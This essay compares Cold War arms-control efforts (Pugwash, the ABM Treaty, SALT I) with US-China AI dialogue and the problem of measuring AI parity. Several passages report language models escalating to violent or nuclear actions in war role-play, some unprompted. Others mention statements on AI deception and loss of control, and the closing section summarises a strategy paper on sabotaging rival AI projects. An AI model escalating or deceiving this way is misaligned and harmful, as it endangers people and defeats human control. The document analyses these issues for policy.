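Her case for opening the channel is persuasive, but "voluntary and non-binding" is a less convincing description of what made the Cold War measures work. The memorandum required delivery of messages, and the 1971 agreement required immediate notice of certain accidents, although neither limited any weapons. The hotline did not produce the missile treaties. American and Soviet negotiators drafted its upgrade to satellite links, along with the 1971 rules, in working groups of the SALT talks on missiles.

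## The Pugwash conferences and today's meetings of US and Chinese AI scientists

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet experts disagreed about whether defences against nuclear missiles made war more likely. They argued partly at private meetings of scientists, the best known of which were the Pugwash conferences. Admirers credit these conferences with changing the Soviet government's mind. American and Chinese AI scientists now hold similar meetings. The earlier meetings probably achieved less than their admirers think, and expectations for today's should depend partly on that record.

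### How the conferences began

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had quit the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, helped organise the meeting. Rotblat (2001) recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations under Stalin, and that planning could begin only after Stalin died in 1953. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Later conferences met elsewhere but kept the name.

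The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1962 that the purpose of the Pugwash conferences was for Western and Soviet scientists to get to know each other and understand the different ways of thinking behind their political quarrel, not to reach formal agreements. Their talks could still reach governments, because many of the scientists had close ties to their own. Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation in 1957, was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which Rotblat says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* was partly responsible for military research. Several of the Americans advised presidents. Because the other side could not treat a scientist's idea as an offer, scientists could suggest ideas that no diplomat would risk and then report the reaction at home. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel compares such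 people to scouts who map technical ground before the governments' own experts move in.

### Why a shield could speed up an arms race

By the early 1960s, both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A group of American scientists thought that ABMs would fail to stop some of the incoming missiles and, though defensive, would provoke the other side.

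In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986), Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explained the problem of bombers getting through air defences. In a conventional war, a defence that shoots down a tenth of the bombers in each raid is worth having, because a force of 100 shrinks to 90, then to 81, and no single raid destroys a city. With nuclear weapons, one bomber that gets through can destroy a city.

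An example with invented numbers shows how a missile shield can lead the other side to build more warheads. Suppose the United States thinks it can deter a Soviet attack by being able to land 200 warheads on the Soviet Union afterwards. Without a Soviet shield, it needs 200 warheads that would survive the attack. If the Soviet Union builds a shield and cautious American planners assume it will stop three quarters of them, they need 800. If the shield in fact stops only a quarter, 600 would arrive, three times as many as before. The Soviet Union would have paid for a defence that left it more exposed, and its planners, seeing 800 American warheads, would want more missiles too.

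This argument depends on warheads being cheaper to add than interceptors and on planners on both sides preparing for the worst. It does not apply to a small nuclear power that cannot afford to respond. The United States therefore justified its own limited missile defense in 1967 as protection against China.

### From Udaipur to Moscow

Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, at the end of January 1964. The Soviet delegates disagreed. Their government had just heard a similar idea through an official channel. On 16 January, the head of the US arms control agency, William Foster, told Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes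 Dobrynin's memoir on the conversation. The United States also proposed a verified freeze on offensive and defensive missiles that month, and a Pugwash newsletter (1964) described the Soviet response as lukewarm at best.

A smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, continued the discussions. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the American side, which the Ford Foundation funded, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, secured Soviet cooperation. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, the group first met off the record for two weeks in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its topics included anti-missile systems.

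*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes of the group's meeting in Moscow in December 1967, shows in unusual detail how the argument stood after nearly four years. The seven Americans included Doty, Ruina, Kennedy's former science adviser Jerome Wiesner, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet that could move forward but not back. His colleague George Rathjens said that the United States was responding to Soviet ABMs, perhaps excessively, by putting several warheads on each missile.

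Several Soviet participants were unconvinced. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, replied that engineers would go on improving missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he accepted that defences might affect the number of missiles. Aleksandr Shchukin, a specialist in radio physics, agreed and said that improving one's defences was perfectly moral.

A change in the American position pleased the Soviet side. Millionshchikov recalled that in 1964 he and his colleagues had not thought Ruina's proposal worth analysing. In their view, a country that remembered the destruction of the Second World War could not give up its defences while the other side kept its offensive missiles. Wiesner had now brought a paper that considered limiting defences and offensive missiles together, and the historian Vladimir Khvostov called this very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. The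 usual account, in which American scientists taught Soviet ones that defence was dangerous, leaves out this concession.

The Soviet scientists had also changed their position and were now willing to study how to keep ABM systems small. The two sides agreed on twelve questions to study further. One was which limits would need no inspection inside either country. But Millionshchikov thought it was too early to take the questions to his government, because a Soviet leader would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers.

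On 27 June 1968, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said publicly that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. President Johnson announced the coming talks on 1 July. According to the State Department's official history, the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August came on the eve of a formal announcement and derailed the plan. When the SALT talks opened in 1969, Shchukin sat on the Soviet delegation and Kissinger directed American policy from the White House.

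### What changed the Soviet position

Many participants later gave the scientists much of the credit. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, helped to change their government's position and so contributed to the ABM Treaty of 1972. Velikhov (1989) also writes, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, that Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case in *Unarmed Forces*, a history of the scientists' and doctors' movements against nuclear war. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) describe it as still the standard work.

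In slides for a later lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) also offers a reason why such influence would work better in Moscow than in Washington: respected Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists competed with other groups for access. The 1980s fit this pattern. Soviet scientists tried to talk the United States out of President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield. Von Hippel thinks they had a negligible direct effect on the American debate but helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a shield of his own.

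Much of this testimony comes from people with an interest in showing that the scientists had influence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which Soviet scientists credited American physicists with having changed senior Soviet minds in the late 1960s. The letter asked whether American scientists still held the same views after Reagan's speech, so its writers had a reason to be complimentary. Millionshchikov claimed even more in a 1972 draft report, quoted by Evangelista, which listed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and SALT I among the results of Pugwash proposals. But in December 1967, four years after the test ban was signed, his colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov had complained that not one Pugwash proposal had been implemented.

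Other explanations for the Soviet change are at least as strong:

- **Cost.** Foy Kohler of the State Department told the American scientists before they left for Moscow that Premier Kosygin was conscious of costs, though he doubted that Brezhnev and the military were. The *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) also suggested that money might lead Moscow to slow or limit its deployment.
- **Technical failure.** The Soviet Union completed only about half of the ABM launchers it had planned around Moscow. Its engineers could have learned the system's limits from their own tests.
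- **Parity.** On the day Johnson announced the talks, Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, told ABC's audience that the Soviet general staff would never have agreed to them from a weaker position.
- **The American shield.** In September 1967, Washington announced an ABM system of its own, so Moscow now had something to gain from a treaty that limited both.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the scientists' argument to Kosygin in person at the official summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, which the Foreign Service Journal (2020) dates to 23–25 June 1967. Kosygin was not persuaded then, and by McNamara's account he answered angrily that defence was moral. But Soviet leaders were now hearing the argument from the top of the US government, a year before the Soviet announcement, and Pugwash was no longer needed to deliver it.

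Fear of a better American missile defense is enough to explain why Moscow would want a treaty, so the scientists' influence is plausible but not needed to explain it. A memorandum from Millionshchikov or Artsimovich to the leadership before June 1968 would be much better evidence than any memoir. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives, but they held less than one might hope, according to an interviewer's notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. On the American side, the experts' main achievement was to persuade their own government, which then took the idea into official negotiations.

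In *Reflections 1957-2003*, Ruth Adams, who attended Pugwash from the beginning, objected that an interviewer was asking the wrong question when he or she wanted encounters that had changed policy. Adams may have been right, since the record best supports a slow effect on people. Some Soviet advisers had been hearing and disputing the American case for four years by the time cost, parity and the American programme gave their leaders a reason to negotiate.

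### Whom the delegates served

Kraft and colleagues note that some critics have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The December 1967 meeting partly supports this view. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the men on the Soviet side, including the observers in the back row. Among them were an officer of the General Staff, a deputy chairman of the commission that ran the arms industry, and a KGB colonel. Shchukin was a lieutenant general. The group spent much of its time on Vietnam, where the Soviet members stayed close to their government's position. Doty said the American force had about 2,200 delivery vehicles and asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop building. Millionshchikov replied with general remarks about confidence.

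The Americans also had instructions of a sort. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) show that officials briefed them three weeks before the trip. The officials hoped the scientists could bring the Soviet government into formal talks, named the Soviet weapons they most wanted to learn about, and suggested what to say about multiple warheads. Doty told his hosts that the group's views were close to the administration's.

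Delegates like these were poor guides to what independent Soviet scientists thought. But because they included a general and a KGB colonel, talking to them was a very effective way to get an argument into the Soviet system. The risk was in treating the friendliness of the talks as evidence of Soviet intentions. Wiesner saw this risk, and when Millionshchikov stressed mutual trust, Wiesner replied that they should ask how an agreement might work without it.

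### The meetings of AI scientists

The nearest successor to Pugwash in form is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four of them:

| Meeting | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
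| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems and the risk of losing control of them |

The Shanghai meeting, the latest of the four, included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The participants' standing gives the statements weight with the public, but most of the people who agreed to them were already worried about AI. The 1967 meeting was valuable largely because Shchukin disagreed, had a post in the weapons establishment, and went on to negotiate. To have the same effect, a dialogue about AI would need to include Chinese and American officials who doubt that the risks are serious.

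The track II dialogue on AI and national security is closer to Doty's study group. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part for seven years. He discussed it with the China specialist Ryan Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva* (July 2026), where they stressed the two countries' shared concern about cyberattacks and biological threats that AI makes easier. Seven years is long enough for the same people to return to an argument, as Ruina and Millionshchikov did. The dialogue also continued through the years when official contact on AI barely existed.

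No known public document shows that either series of meetings has changed a government's policy. Experts had been discussing AI and national security in private for five years when Biden and Xi issued their 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Those talks may have influenced the statement, but officials could also have reached the idea on their own. Historians still disagree about Pugwash's influence half a century later, even with some of the archives open, so the lack of proof today is little evidence for or against the influence of the current meetings.

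Joint technical work is even harder to find. The closest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), a shared review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The report summarises research, but it does not involve American and Chinese teams running tests together, as American and Soviet seismologists did in the Soviet Union in 1986. Ankit Panda's proposal for an exchange of verification experts would come closer to that kind of collaboration.

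Scientists who agree with each other may also have different priorities from their governments. Before a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups put safety first, but governments put building their own capacity first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

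### Company secrets, export controls and open research

Wiesner could tell his Soviet colleagues that he had studied ABM systems closely as an engineer, and Shchukin helped to run the commission responsible for Soviet ones. A professor at an AI safety meeting today may know much less about the newest AI systems, because companies build them and keep many details secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that these companies may undervalue national interests and want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. Company researchers would supply the missing knowledge, but their employers compete with the Chinese companies at the meeting and decide what staff may disclose.

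Evangelista also asks, but does not answer, whether scientists in China have the access to leaders that Soviet academicians had, and whether those leaders could act on the scientists' advice if the security establishment objected.

Technical exchange can also strengthen a rival. At the 1967 meeting, Artsimovich pleaded for American computers, which Soviet scientists needed for research. Wiesner had favoured freer sales while in government, but he replied that advanced computers were essential to an ABM system and that selling them had military drawbacks. American officials now make a similar argument about AI chips. The case against missile defence was unusually safe to share, since the United States lost little by telling the Soviet Union that its missile defences would not work. Evidence that a way of using AI endangers its own user is similarly safe to share, but a detailed method for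 drawing out a model's dangerous abilities is not, because someone could use the method to obtain those abilities.

Some Americans also value dialogue for what it reveals about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks show how China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable. She also mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The officials who briefed Doty's group had a similar interest, and the talks went ahead anyway. But a Chinese ministry that reads Chu's remarks has good reason to send people who know little, or to tell its delegates not to share much.

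Travel is another obstacle. In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Since 2020, the US government has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students with links to military research. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research. Contact is still much easier than it was in 1967, when the American physical chemist Franklin Long wished he could invite a Soviet colleague as freely as an Italian one, without going through two foreign ministries. Evangelista points out that American and Chinese scientists have so many ties that meetings on arms control are less special than they were in the Cold War.

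The greatest advantage today is the open research literature, which lets a sceptic check a claim without attending a meeting. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries and another simulated the consequences of their decisions. All five tended to escalate, and most produced violent or even nuclear escalation in a few runs. A later test of twelve newer models, one of them Chinese, found that some took catastrophic actions without being told to, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

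Developers have since replaced these models, and the results came from role-play, so they do not show how a current military system would behave. Both countries can still test the finding. A Chinese military laboratory that doubts the finding can run the same scenarios on its own systems and keep the results secret. If its systems also escalate, it has a reason for caution that does not require it to trust American research.

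## The ABM Treaty and SALT I, and the missing agreed balance in AI

On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I, that for the first time limited their countries' long-range nuclear forces. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. SALT I is probably the hardest Cold War precedent to repeat for AI, because it depended on a balance of forces that both governments could measure and were willing to accept.

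### Why a shield can make a first strike tempting

Besides provoking the other side to build more warheads, a shield can make a crisis more dangerous before anyone has built anything new.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and either could destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. The attacker would then face retaliation with the remaining 200, which is probably enough to deter it. Now suppose each country also has 300 interceptors and needs two to stop one warhead, so its shield can stop 150 warheads.

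| What the shield faces | Warheads launched | Stopped | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| An all-out attack | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Retaliation by a country that has lost 800 warheads | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The shield does little for a country that waits for the other to attack, but it stops three quarters of the retaliation against a country that attacks first. In a crisis, each government would know that the other had this incentive, and might strike to avoid being struck first. With only 100 interceptors, a shield could stop 50 warheads, and 150 would still arrive. A low ceiling on interceptors therefore preserves each side's ability to retaliate, and so the other side's reason not to attack, but it requires each government to deliberately leave its own people exposed.

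### From Glassboro to Moscow

Before McNamara argued unsuccessfully against ABMs at Glassboro in June 1967, Kosygin told Johnson that the trouble came far more from offensive weapons, according to the American record, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Johnson answered that McNamara was anxious to meet Soviet military representatives and look for ways to prevent an ABM race. According to the State Department history, the Soviet leaders then delayed talks by linking them to settlements in the Middle East and Vietnam.

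Meanwhile the Soviet Union was catching up in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that could reach the other superpower. Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, count 701 Soviet ICBM launchers at the end of 1967 and 1,511 at the end of 1971. The American number stayed at 1,054 throughout.

The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and within a year or so the two governments had largely swapped positions. Moscow now wanted a treaty on ABMs alone, while Washington refused to limit defences unless the Soviet Union also stopped adding offensive missiles. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise in private, bypassing the official delegations. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, date the link between defensive and offensive limits to February–May 1971, when Nixon secretly taped about 100 relevant conversations.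 The compromise joined a permanent treaty on ABMs to a temporary freeze on launchers. The freeze barely constrained the United States, which had no plans to add launchers in the next five years, whereas the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year.

### The terms

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, reduced to 1 in 1974 | 2, reduced to 1 in 1974 |
| Interceptors per site | 100 | 100 |
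| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The agreement, reprinted in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), forbids either side to start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but it does not state ICBM totals. The figure of 1,618 is an American estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) gives 1,607, and an error of eleven silos would have made no difference to either side's security.

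A country had to scrap one older launcher for each submarine launcher it added beyond its 1972 number. The United States could reach 710 submarine launchers by giving up 54 old ICBMs. The combined land and submarine totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American launchers and about 2,358 Soviet ones.

The ABM Treaty was much tighter. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains its limits. Each side could have one site to protect its capital and another to protect a field of ICBMs. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. The treaty also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile land launchers. If someone invented a defence based on new physical principles,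 the two sides would discuss limits on it.

The negotiators could not agree on some definitions, including what made a missile "heavy", so the American delegation read out its own definition of a heavy missile, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet side claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the Americans rejected the claim. The text that the Federation of American Scientists publishes under the same title includes the Soviet claim and the American rejection one after the other, with the dispute unresolved.

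### What made the bargain possible

The negotiators limited launchers because both countries could count them. Silos are large, slow to build and fixed in place, and each country could watch the other's from space. Neither could see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

Both sides also accepted that they were roughly equal. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the highest-ranking American officer, spoke of relative strategic parity when Nixon signed, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history, defines parity as the ability of either side to do unacceptable damage in return after suffering a devastating first strike. Unequal ceilings were tolerable under this definition. The Soviet Union kept 38% more missile launchers, while the United States had more than twice as many warheads,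 more accurate missiles, a stronger bomber force and bases close to Soviet territory, so each government could tell its own sceptics that it had not lost.

The ability to retaliate after a surprise attack let a government tolerate mistakes about the other side's forces, so it could sign an agreement without knowing exactly what they were. By Norris and Cochran's count, American submarines carried 2,384 warheads at the end of 1972. If only a tenth of those had survived a surprise attack, they would still have outnumbered the 200 interceptors that the ABM Treaty then allowed the Soviet Union.

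But neither side accepted parity gladly. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that better technology would restore an American advantage. The Vietnam War was weighing on Washington, and Brezhnev, according to ChinaFile, told President Gerald Ford in 1974 that the billions going into nuclear weapons "would be much better spent for the benefit of the people". Both governments judged that they could not escape parity soon at a price they were willing to pay.

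### The warheads that the agreement left out

Nixon and Kissinger put their hopes in the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. MIRVs affect a crisis much as a shield does. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. If each missile carries three, the attacker needs only 667 missiles to destroy all 1,000 silos and keeps 333. The extra warheads make a previously foolish first strike tempting, at least for a planner who ignores submarines and bombers.

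In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs that the other was bound to refuse. The United States wanted on-site inspection. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The United States began deploying MIRVs that year and was in no hurry to give up its lead, which turned out to be short. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

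| Strategic warheads | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Pentagon, January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| Norris and Cochran, end of 1972 | 7,873 | 2,573 |
| Norris and Cochran, end of 1980 | 10,608 | 7,480 |

The two counts differ most for the United States, by more than 2,000 warheads in 1972, chiefly because they rest on different assumptions about how many weapons its bombers carried, but they show the same trend. By Norris and Cochran's figures, Soviet warheads nearly tripled in eight years, while Soviet missile launchers and bombers increased by only 13%. American warheads rose by a third, while American launchers and bombers declined slightly.

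The Pentagon history concludes that SALT made the arms race worse, because it permitted modernisation and did not limit MIRVs. This overstates SALT's causal role, since the United States had developed and deployed MIRVs before it signed any agreement. But fear of Soviet missile defences had been a major reason for the MIRV programme, and the programme continued even after the ABM Treaty removed most of that danger. Military planners now valued the extra warheads for the targets they could hit.

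### The attack on SALT and the end of détente

The unequal ceilings were easy to attack in Washington. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence budgets, led the critics, and the Senate gave its approval with a demand for equal numbers in any future treaty. The next agreement would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so Nixon let Jackson choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

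By the mid-1970s the critics were making a larger argument, that the new Soviet missiles could destroy America's ICBMs in a surprise attack. A president could then retaliate only against Soviet cities, they said, which would invite the destruction of American ones. A common estimate was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. In 1976, a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged the intelligence agencies' more cautious view, and later official estimates moved towards the panel's. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* argued that the Soviet Union had shown no restraint after SALT I.

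The critics were right that Soviet warheads were multiplying, but they and the intelligence agencies were badly wrong about the missiles' accuracy, as Podvig found in Soviet archives. American analysts believed that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners, working from their own flight tests, put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. American intelligence credited the Soviet force of around 1980 with an ability to destroy silos that it barely reached in 1991, the year the country dissolved. Some projections also gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, whereas Norris and Cochran count 6,420 in 1985. American satellites had counted the silos well, but the political fight was about the quality of the missiles inside them, which analysts had to guess.

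President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, with equal ceilings, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to Atomic Archive's *The Arms Race Resumes*, Soviet troops then invaded Afghanistan, Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration in January 1980, and President Reagan began a large military build-up the following year. Détente had also lost support over human rights, especially Soviet limits on Jewish emigration, and over proxy wars in several regions.

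The ABM Treaty lasted much longer. President George W. Bush, who wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, gave Russia the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. By then the United States was far stronger than Russia, and its government no longer thought a limit designed for two equals was worth keeping.

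### What the limits were worth

The ABM Treaty is the best argument for SALT. For thirty years neither country built a nationwide missile defence, so neither had to build the extra missiles needed to overwhelm one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping make later cuts in offensive weapons possible. Nobody can say exactly how much money it saved. The United States closed its only ABM site in 1976, after a few months of full operation, which suggests that it might have abandoned missile defence for a time even without the treaty. Still, a government is more likely to give up a disappointing weapon if it knows that its rival is barred from building one.

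The case for the Interim Agreement is weaker. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, says the agreement was not significant as arms control. The agreement's defenders point to predictability, because a planner who knows that the other side will have no more than about 2,358 missile launchers does not need to prepare for 4,000. The Arms Control Association adds that SALT set the pattern for later, more ambitious treaties. It also quotes the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who made a modest claim that the record supports. He wrote in 1980, when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, that some international control over the arms of an aggressive Soviet Union was better than none.

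The nuclear balance kept shifting throughout the Cold War and did not settle into a long, stable stand-off after the Cuban missile crisis. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written just after the Geneva talks of May 2024, criticises essays on AI that assume such a stand-off. Drawing on the historian Hal Brands, it traces the balance from an American monopoly through the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet build-up and parity to the American stealth aircraft and precision weapons of the 1980s. A new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield, whereas new AI capabilities arrive every few months, so ChinaTalk expects changes at least as dramatic to happen much faster. It calls it absurd to think that either country would restrain its own developers before progress has visibly levelled off, but sees some value in talks that make each side's work more transparent.

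This is a good corrective, but it doesn't rule out agreement in a changing competition, because SALT I was reached in one. Soviet launchers multiplied during the talks, and American warheads multiplied after them. Throughout, each country could still have destroyed the other after absorbing a first strike. This gave the negotiators something constant to work from as the balance shifted, and the launchers they were discussing would be much the same when the agreement was signed.

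### What the United States and China would count

An AI version of SALT would need a unit for comparing the two sides, and the obvious choice is the ability of each country's best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's AI Index compared test scores instead, and found that the American lead on one popular exam of general knowledge shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Part of that convergence occurred because the exam had become too easy to separate the best models.

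Public models may also be the wrong thing to compare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected institutions, so a ranking of products on general sale would have left Mythos out. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, the company's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models that outsiders can test are still some months behind the best American ones.

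Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, looks more like missiles because it comes from physical objects. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data and China about 15%, though the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Chris McGuire, the former arms control official, found a much larger gap when he compared the output of new chips. He estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 5% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2025 and about 2% in 2027. Neither figure shows how much computing power China can use, which also depends on chips it imports, smuggles or rents in other countries. Negotiators would also have to decide whose total includes an American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf, an issue similar to the Soviet complaint about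 NATO's submarines.

In AI talent, even which country leads depends on how talent is measured. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers behind papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Many of those with first degrees from China worked in the United States, and they can move.

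Military adoption of AI matters most for a war and is the hardest to measure. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Contracts show what a military wants to buy, but not whether the product works or officers rely on it. No public estimate compares the American and Chinese armed forces on either point.

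Depending on the measure, the United States is about seven months ahead of China, five times ahead, twenty times ahead, or behind. Unequal strengths did not prevent SALT I, which in effect exchanged Soviet launchers for American warheads and technology. But such an exchange requires rough agreement on what each item is worth, which was difficult to reach even inside one government. At a Pentagon breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger suggested giving the Soviet Union the edge in total launchers in return for an American edge in MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, replied that "MIRV's are a lot of crap", because he thought accuracy and the weight a missile could carry mattered more. American officials would have similar arguments over whether 100,000 advanced chips are worth more than a six-month lead in models, and the value of those chips would change with the next improvement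 in software.

### A lead that may grow or vanish

A lead in missiles changed slowly, so an agreement based on one year's numbers would still be roughly fair the next year. The Soviet Union added launchers faster than any other country in the late 1960s, but still needed about two years to go from 701 ICBMs to parity with the American 1,054.

A lead in AI could grow or shrink quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability of the best models in both countries doubles every six months and that China is six months behind. The best American model is then twice as capable as the best Chinese one. If American models become good enough to speed up American AI research, the doubling time there might fall to four months. After a year, American ability would have doubled three times and Chinese ability twice, raising the ratio from two to four, and the lead would keep growing if both rates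 held. But if Chinese developers copy the new methods, train on the outputs of American models or steal the models, the ratio could fall to nearly one within months.

If leads compound, a treaty that fixed today's ratio would end China's last chance to catch up and deny the United States a decisive advantage it might otherwise have had. If leads vanish, the United States would be giving up little of lasting value and should welcome any concession in return. Neither government can be sure which will happen, and each has a reason to exaggerate in the direction that improves its terms. The MIRV decision is an uncomfortable precedent because the United States kept a lead it could have traded, lost most of it within a few years, and then feared the same weapon in Soviet hands. A lead in AI would be even harder to trade if its holder believed that the lead might decide the whole contest.

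### Sabotage as a substitute for parity

*Superintelligence Strategy*, an influential paper published in March 2025, argues that AI already has its own version of mutual deterrence, without equal forces or an agreement. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang wrote the paper. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

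In their view, a state that alone controlled AI far beyond human ability might be able to disarm everyone else, and a state that lost control of such a system might endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds. It also has the means, because large AI projects depend on big, visible data centres, ordinary software and thousands of employees. It could begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally attack power plants or bomb the data centres. Since each state knows this, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, neither can expect to get away with a bid for dominance. They recommend making this balance safer, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

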